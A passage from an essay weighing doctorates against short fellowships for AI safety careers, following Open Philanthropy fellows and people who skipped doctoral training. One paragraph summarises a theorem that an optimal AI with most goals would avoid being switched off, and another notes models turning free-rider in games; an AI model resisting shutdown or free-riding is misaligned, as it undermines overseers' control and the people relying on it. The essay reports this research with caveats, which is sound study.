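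This is close to Gleave's case for training more research leads, but it only partly supports doing a doctorate. MATS thinks people get better at reasoning about AI safety by doing a lot of it alongside others who do it well. A five-year doctorate could provide this in a university group that works on safety, but not if the thesis is on an unrelated topic. Academics valued connectors more highly than the companies or small organisations did, so universities may be one of the better places to become a connector.

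Short fellowships mostly focus on carrying out research. The reply about tracking programmes, apparently from someone at MATS, says that more and more of its mentors care mainly about how well fellows do this. It was addressed to someone who disagreed with this emphasis, and says that most of the technical mentors that person rates highly seem to think people can learn strategy and research taste on the job.

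### The shortage of senior people

John Teichman did another 23 interviews for MATS in the last quarter of 2025, with hiring managers, research leads and funders. His report summarises impressions and gives no counts for most findings. The main problem he describes is a shortage of senior researchers to supervise everyone else, which Kidd also described. Even organisations with money to spend therefore looked for people who could, from the first day, set an agenda and work with little help.

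Training more beginners faster helps the field little if nobody can supervise them, and the unemployed extension fellows may have been early examples of this problem. Senior people also take years to train, whether in universities or in jobs. If the field had too few of them in 2025, part of the reason is that too few people began long training five or ten years earlier.

In the interviews, though, employers relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, and gave less weight to credentials such as doctorates, and even to publications. They learned little from ordinary academic references, because professors describe all their students as brilliant. References from fellowships were more useful, since a known safety researcher watches the fellow work. But some employers said that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher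 from someone who performs well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people. Kidd has said that MATS is considering a residency of one to two years for senior researchers.

Neither route helps much for some jobs. At the leading AI companies, the people who build safety measures into products need senior software skills that usually come from years in industry, and the companies mostly fill these posts with engineers they already employ.

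Employers also expected to need fewer juniors to carry out technical work within two to five years. Senior engineers were getting much more out of AI coding tools than junior ones, who often accepted bad code without noticing. Most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the everyday experiments.

In the 2024 interviews, predictions about future needs had followed no consistent pattern. When asked whether the 2024 report was still accurate, MATS said it hadn't formally checked but that the three types still seemed sound. Employers' preferences can shift noticeably in about eighteen months, which is a problem for anyone who chooses training based on what employers currently want. Someone who started a five-year doctorate in autumn 2024, hoping to become a connector, did so when hardly anyone was hiring connectors,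 and will finish in 2029, about two years after most of these employers expected connectors to be in greater demand.

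## What doctoral students and people who skipped the doctorate went on to do

Open Philanthropy chose its 41 AI fellows between 2018 and 2022, before anyone knew how their careers would turn out, so they are a fairer sample of doctoral students than a list of famous researchers would be. They were still not typical, since Open Philanthropy rejected more than 95% of applicants in every year for which it published the number who applied.

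### The first two classes

The fellows from 2018 and 2019 have had the longest to use their training. The table shows what those 15 people were doing as of December 2026, according to public biographies, a few of which date from 2024. It leaves out the other 26 fellows.

| | 2018 class | 2019 class |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 7 | 8 |
| Confirmed doctorate | 6 | 8 |
| Known to have left for good without one | 0 | 0 |
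| University faculty | 3 | 3 |
| Other academic posts | 1 | 1 |
| Companies | 3 | 3 |
| Current job unknown | 0 | 1 |
| Work on safety, alignment or interpretability | 3 | 2 |

Felix Berkenkamp's doctorate is the only one unconfirmed, because Bosch's *Felix Berkenkamp* covers his research but not his education. Pratyusha Kalluri has a Stanford doctorate, according to Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Pratyusha Kalluri*, but is the one person whose job is unknown.

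Aidan Gomez came closest to dropping out when he paused his doctorate to start Cohere, a company that builds language models. Oxford still granted him the degree in 2024.

Finishing a doctorate didn't lead most of the 15 into safety. Noam Brown went to Meta, where he helped build an AI that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, and then to OpenAI to work on multi-step reasoning. Michael Janner also joined OpenAI, where he works on language modelling, reinforcement learning and ChatGPT. Jon Gauthier studies how the brain handles language. Open Philanthropy had picked all of them partly for their interest in the long-term effects of AI, but by 2023 Gomez was dismissing public debate about human extinction as a waste of time (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use of our time…’*).

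The five people in the last row do quite different things:

- Aditi Raghunathan, an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon, studies why the most advanced models fail and how to make them safer, according to TWIML AI's *Aditi Raghunathan*.
- Smitha Milli works at Meta on pluralistic alignment, which means aligning AI with people who have different values, according to Foresight Institute's *Smitha Milli*.
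- Julius Adebayo co-founded Guide Labs, which has released a language model whose every output can be traced to its training data, according to MIT News.
- Ruth Fong teaches at Princeton and develops ways to understand AI models, according to Princeton University's *Ruth Fong*.
- Berkenkamp works on systems that learn by trial and error without breaking safety constraints.

The total depends heavily on what counts as safety. Counting only the first three, whose work is most clearly about advanced AI, gives 3 out of 15, or 20% (95% confidence interval about 4% to 48%). Including research on reliability and the social effects of algorithms would add at least Andrew Ilyas, Lydia Liu and Kalluri, for a total of eight.

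Open Philanthropy's 2018 and 2019 classes are a poor guide to what happens to people who start a doctorate in order to work on alignment, because few of these students were working on alignment when they were chosen. None of the seven profiles from 2018 and only one of the eight from 2019 (Milli's) describes research on aligning AI with human values or keeping increasingly capable systems safe, compared with eight of the eleven from 2022. The first two classes' careers therefore don't show that doctorates draw people away from safety.

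Dan Hendrycks and Ethan Perez were students in the 2020 class of fellows. Hendrycks went on to co-found the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, and Perez to lead safety research at Anthropic. They are two of the best-known fellows, so their success is weak evidence of how the other eight in their class did.

The Open Philanthropy fellowship may not have changed much for some of these people. Raghunathan also had a doctoral fellowship from Google, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan*, and Liu had one from Microsoft. They would very likely have finished their doctorates without Open Philanthropy's money, so their careers are much better evidence of what strong doctoral students do than of what the grant achieved.

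### Safety research before graduation

Doctoral students can contribute before they graduate, which weakens the timing argument. Collin Burns, for example, was about to start at Berkeley when Open Philanthropy chose him in 2021, and in his second year he published the paper that Lawsen later cited as proof that a doctorate isn't just lost time.

That paper, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, came out in December 2022. Burns and three co-authors wanted to find out whether a model internally represents a statement as true, even when its answer is false. Their method works roughly like this:

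1. Take a yes-or-no question and write two versions, one answered "yes" and one answered "no".
2. Run the model on both and record its internal activity.
3. Train a simple probe that turns each recording into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "yes" version and p⁻ for the "no" version.
4. Choose the probe that makes this quantity as small as possible, averaged over many questions:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

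The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second rules out the trivial solution of giving both a probability of one half. The probe can be trained without labels showing which answers are correct, which would be useful if AI systems ever contain knowledge that people can't check. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' direct answers.

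The paper started a line of research on reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity. But in 2023 Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed, in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, that the paper's probe can pick up whatever feature is most prominent, which may not be the truth. When they added one of two irrelevant words to the end of each example, the probe often detected the word instead.

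Burns had by then moved to OpenAI without finishing his doctorate. He was the lead author there of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), which tested whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, as people may someday have to supervise AI more capable than they are. He produced this influential safety paper, and an earlier one as a student, within about two and a half years of starting graduate school.

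Alex Turner, Lawsen's other example, wasn't an Open Phil fellow. As a doctoral student at Oregon State University, he led the work on *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which first went online in 2019, well before he finished in 2022. The paper gave a mathematical version of an old worry in AI safety, that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gain power and avoid being switched off. He and his co-authors proved that in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategy for most goals is to keep options open, which means avoiding shutdown because an AI that has been switched off has no options left.

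The theorem is about perfectly optimal behaviour, which trained AI systems don't achieve. Turner later thought people were reading too much into it. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper in case it misled people about what real training produces. By then he was at Google DeepMind and had mentored MATS fellows, so he was using his long academic training to help others enter the field more quickly.

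Some students contribute even sooner. Stephen Casper, Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar co-wrote a 2023 paper on the flaws of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots using people's judgements of their answers. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists all three in its class of 2022. Chen hadn't yet started her doctorate in April 2022, so the paper appeared in about her first year. It had many other authors, so it is hard to tell how much she contributed.

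In the earlier break-even formula, p is the value of a student's research relative to direct work, and for Burns in his second year it was probably close to 1. A doctorate like that hardly needs to improve someone's later work to be worthwhile. But people remember these cases because the papers did well. Nobody has measured p for ordinary students, and Lawsen's examples show only that p can be above zero.

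### Fellows who became professors

A professor can multiply the effect of a doctorate by training other people, but this takes longer. Chris Maddison, from the 2018 class, is the best case to follow because he became a professor early. He started his doctorate at Oxford in 2016, finished in 2020 and joined the University of Toronto as an assistant professor the same year.

By November 2026, Maddison's group had six former doctoral students. Two of them, Dami Choi and Daniel Johnson, were at Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for understanding and testing AI systems. The other four were at Huawei, Isomorphic Labs, Magic AI and Thinking Machines, all companies that develop or apply AI. So within ten years of starting his own doctorate, and eight years of receiving the fellowship, Maddison had helped train two people who went on to work at an organisation concerned with AI safety, and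 transformative AI had not yet arrived.

Maddison can't take all the credit, because Choi had a second supervisor, David Duvenaud, and was already a doctoral student in 2020, when Open Philanthropy made Choi a fellow too. Choi might well have ended up at Transluce even if Maddison had taken a job in industry. Maddison is mostly interested in how the structure of data affects what models can do and in AI for medicine and biology. Students don't seem to need a supervisor who specialises in safety to go into it, but without one they have to bring much of the interest themselves.

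Zhijing Jin's history is more encouraging for people with short timelines. She was a doctoral student in Germany and Switzerland when she won the fellowship in 2022, and she is now an assistant professor at Toronto. The Future of Life Institute, which also funded her, lists eleven AI safety papers from her lab. Ten of them date from 2024 or later, and nearly all have someone else as first author. One, *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found that reasoning models tend to become free-riders in games where everyone does better if all contribute. The eleventh, on how language models judge exceptions to moral rules, is from 2022, when she was still a student.

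If many of those first authors are students, Jin's case shows that a professor's students can contribute before they graduate, as the professor did. A student's first useful paper may come a year or two after they arrive. Counting a professor's impact from the first student's graduation, as the Maddison example does, makes academic training look slower than it is.

Even so, some of the other fellows took a long time to reach a position where they could supervise anyone. Max Simchowitz began his doctorate in 2015 and finished in 2021. After three years as a postdoc and a few months on a research fellowship, he became an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon in January 2025, more than nine years after starting his doctorate. Liu joined the Princeton faculty in 2024 after a postdoc at Cornell, according to Princeton University's *Lydia Liu*. Siddharth Karamcheti, who was awarded the fellowship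 in 2019, before starting at Stanford, finished in 2025 and now works on robots at Georgia Tech, according to Georgia Tech's *Siddharth Karamcheti*.

American doctorates usually take 5.7 years, so a student who joined one of these groups in autumn 2025 would graduate in about mid-2031. Someone who thinks there is a good chance of transformative AI by 2030 should therefore give little weight to these newer professors' future graduates, and much more to what their students publish during the doctorate. None of the three professors mainly works on preventing AI catastrophes, so this delay may not matter much for safety in their cases. It matters a great deal for a fellow who wants to start a safety group and is still two or three years from a faculty job.

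### People who skipped the doctorate

The best-known people who skipped the doctorate are the leaders of two interpretability teams. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's, has no bachelor's degree either, which 80,000 Hours mentioned in the title of its 2021 podcast interview with him. He worked at Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Neel Nanda finished his undergraduate mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020 and was leading Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team about three years later.

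Their histories prove that a doctorate isn't necessary for setting an important research agenda, but not that the learning was quick. Olah's widely read essays explaining neural networks date from 2014, and *Zoom In*, which set out his programme of explaining networks through small circuits of neurons, came out in 2020. He spent the years between doing research alongside some of the best people in the field, and that period of about six years is longer than many doctorates. This fits Gleave and colleagues' five-year estimate for research leads, though Olah did much of his learning in companies.

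Nanda was much faster. After Cambridge he tried several research placements, worked under Olah at Anthropic, and then did independent research. His paper *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) showed exactly how a small network had learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A new doctoral student with a good supervisor might have had a similar apprenticeship, but Nanda got his from the person who had largely founded the subfield, which few newcomers can arrange, with or without a doctorate.

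Adebayo, who has a doctorate, argues in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024) that reverse-engineering finished models has given plausible-looking explanations but not systems that people can reliably steer, and that developers should build models to be understandable from the start. Whether or not he is right, we can't assess someone's training just by how senior they became, because either the most successful people without doctorates became leaders of a less useful agenda or he chose the worse one despite his doctorate.

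Short fellowships have also produced founders, though not all of them skipped academic training. Jesse Hoogland, who has a master's degree in physics, took part in MATS and in 2023 co-founded Timaeus, which studies how AI models develop during training. Marius Hobbhahn also took part in MATS and co-founded Apollo Research in 2023 to test models for deception. He had advised most people against doctorates in 2022, but he had been a doctoral student himself, in machine learning at Tübingen. A count of organisations founded by fellowship alumni would include both men, but only Hoogland's case provides much evidence about doing without a doctorate.

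Doctoral students also start organisations. Gleave was in the fifth year of his doctorate when Open Philanthropy chose him, and he co-founded FAR.AI later that year. He could finish his training and still start an organisation while the opportunity was there, although he might have started it sooner if he had been free earlier.

### Why the two groups are hard to compare

Both groups are highly selected, but at different stages of their careers. Open Philanthropy chose its fellows for their promise, so the sample includes people who later left the subject. People cite Olah and Nanda in arguments about doctorates because they succeeded. For every person like them, there may be dozens who skipped a doctorate in the same year, couldn't find a mentor and went back to ordinary software jobs, and nobody has a list of them. Comparing 15 fellows with two famous team leaders would therefore make skipping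 a doctorate look far better than it is.

Open Philanthropy turned down more than 1,100 applications in the first four rounds of its programme for doctoral students. Following up the rejected applicants could show what the programme's money and community added, but not what a doctorate adds, because most of them presumably did doctorates anyway.

The routes also overlap. At least 8 of the 25 students in Open Philanthropy's first three classes had already spent time at an AI company when they were chosen. Maddison was a research scientist at DeepMind during his doctorate. Open Philanthropy described Gomez as a student researcher at Google Brain, and Karamcheti was finishing a year at Facebook's AI laboratory before he started at Stanford. These people may have learned much of what they know at the companies, so we can't tell from their careers what universities taught them.

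Many doctoral students later leave universities for AI companies, and funders disagree about whether this is a success. The Future of Life Institute thinks that moving from its fellowship to a company that is racing to build AGI, and isn't pushing for strong binding regulation, is bad for humanity even if the person joins a safety team. It names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Fellows must agree to give half their gross pay, including stock, to charity if they take such a job within two years of completing the fellowship. Anthropic, by contrast, runs its own fellowship partly to find people to hire. The institute would consider a doctorate that leads quickly to a safety job at OpenAI harmful, while someone who wants more safety researchers inside the companies would count it as one of the best outcomes.

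Ideally, we would compare what a person did on one route with what the same person would have done on the other. Burns comes closest to having tried both, since he spent less than two and a half years as a doctoral student and then went to a company. He might have done even more if he had gone to OpenAI in 2021, but he might also have spent those years on someone else's research agenda, whereas his work as a student showed that he could set his own.
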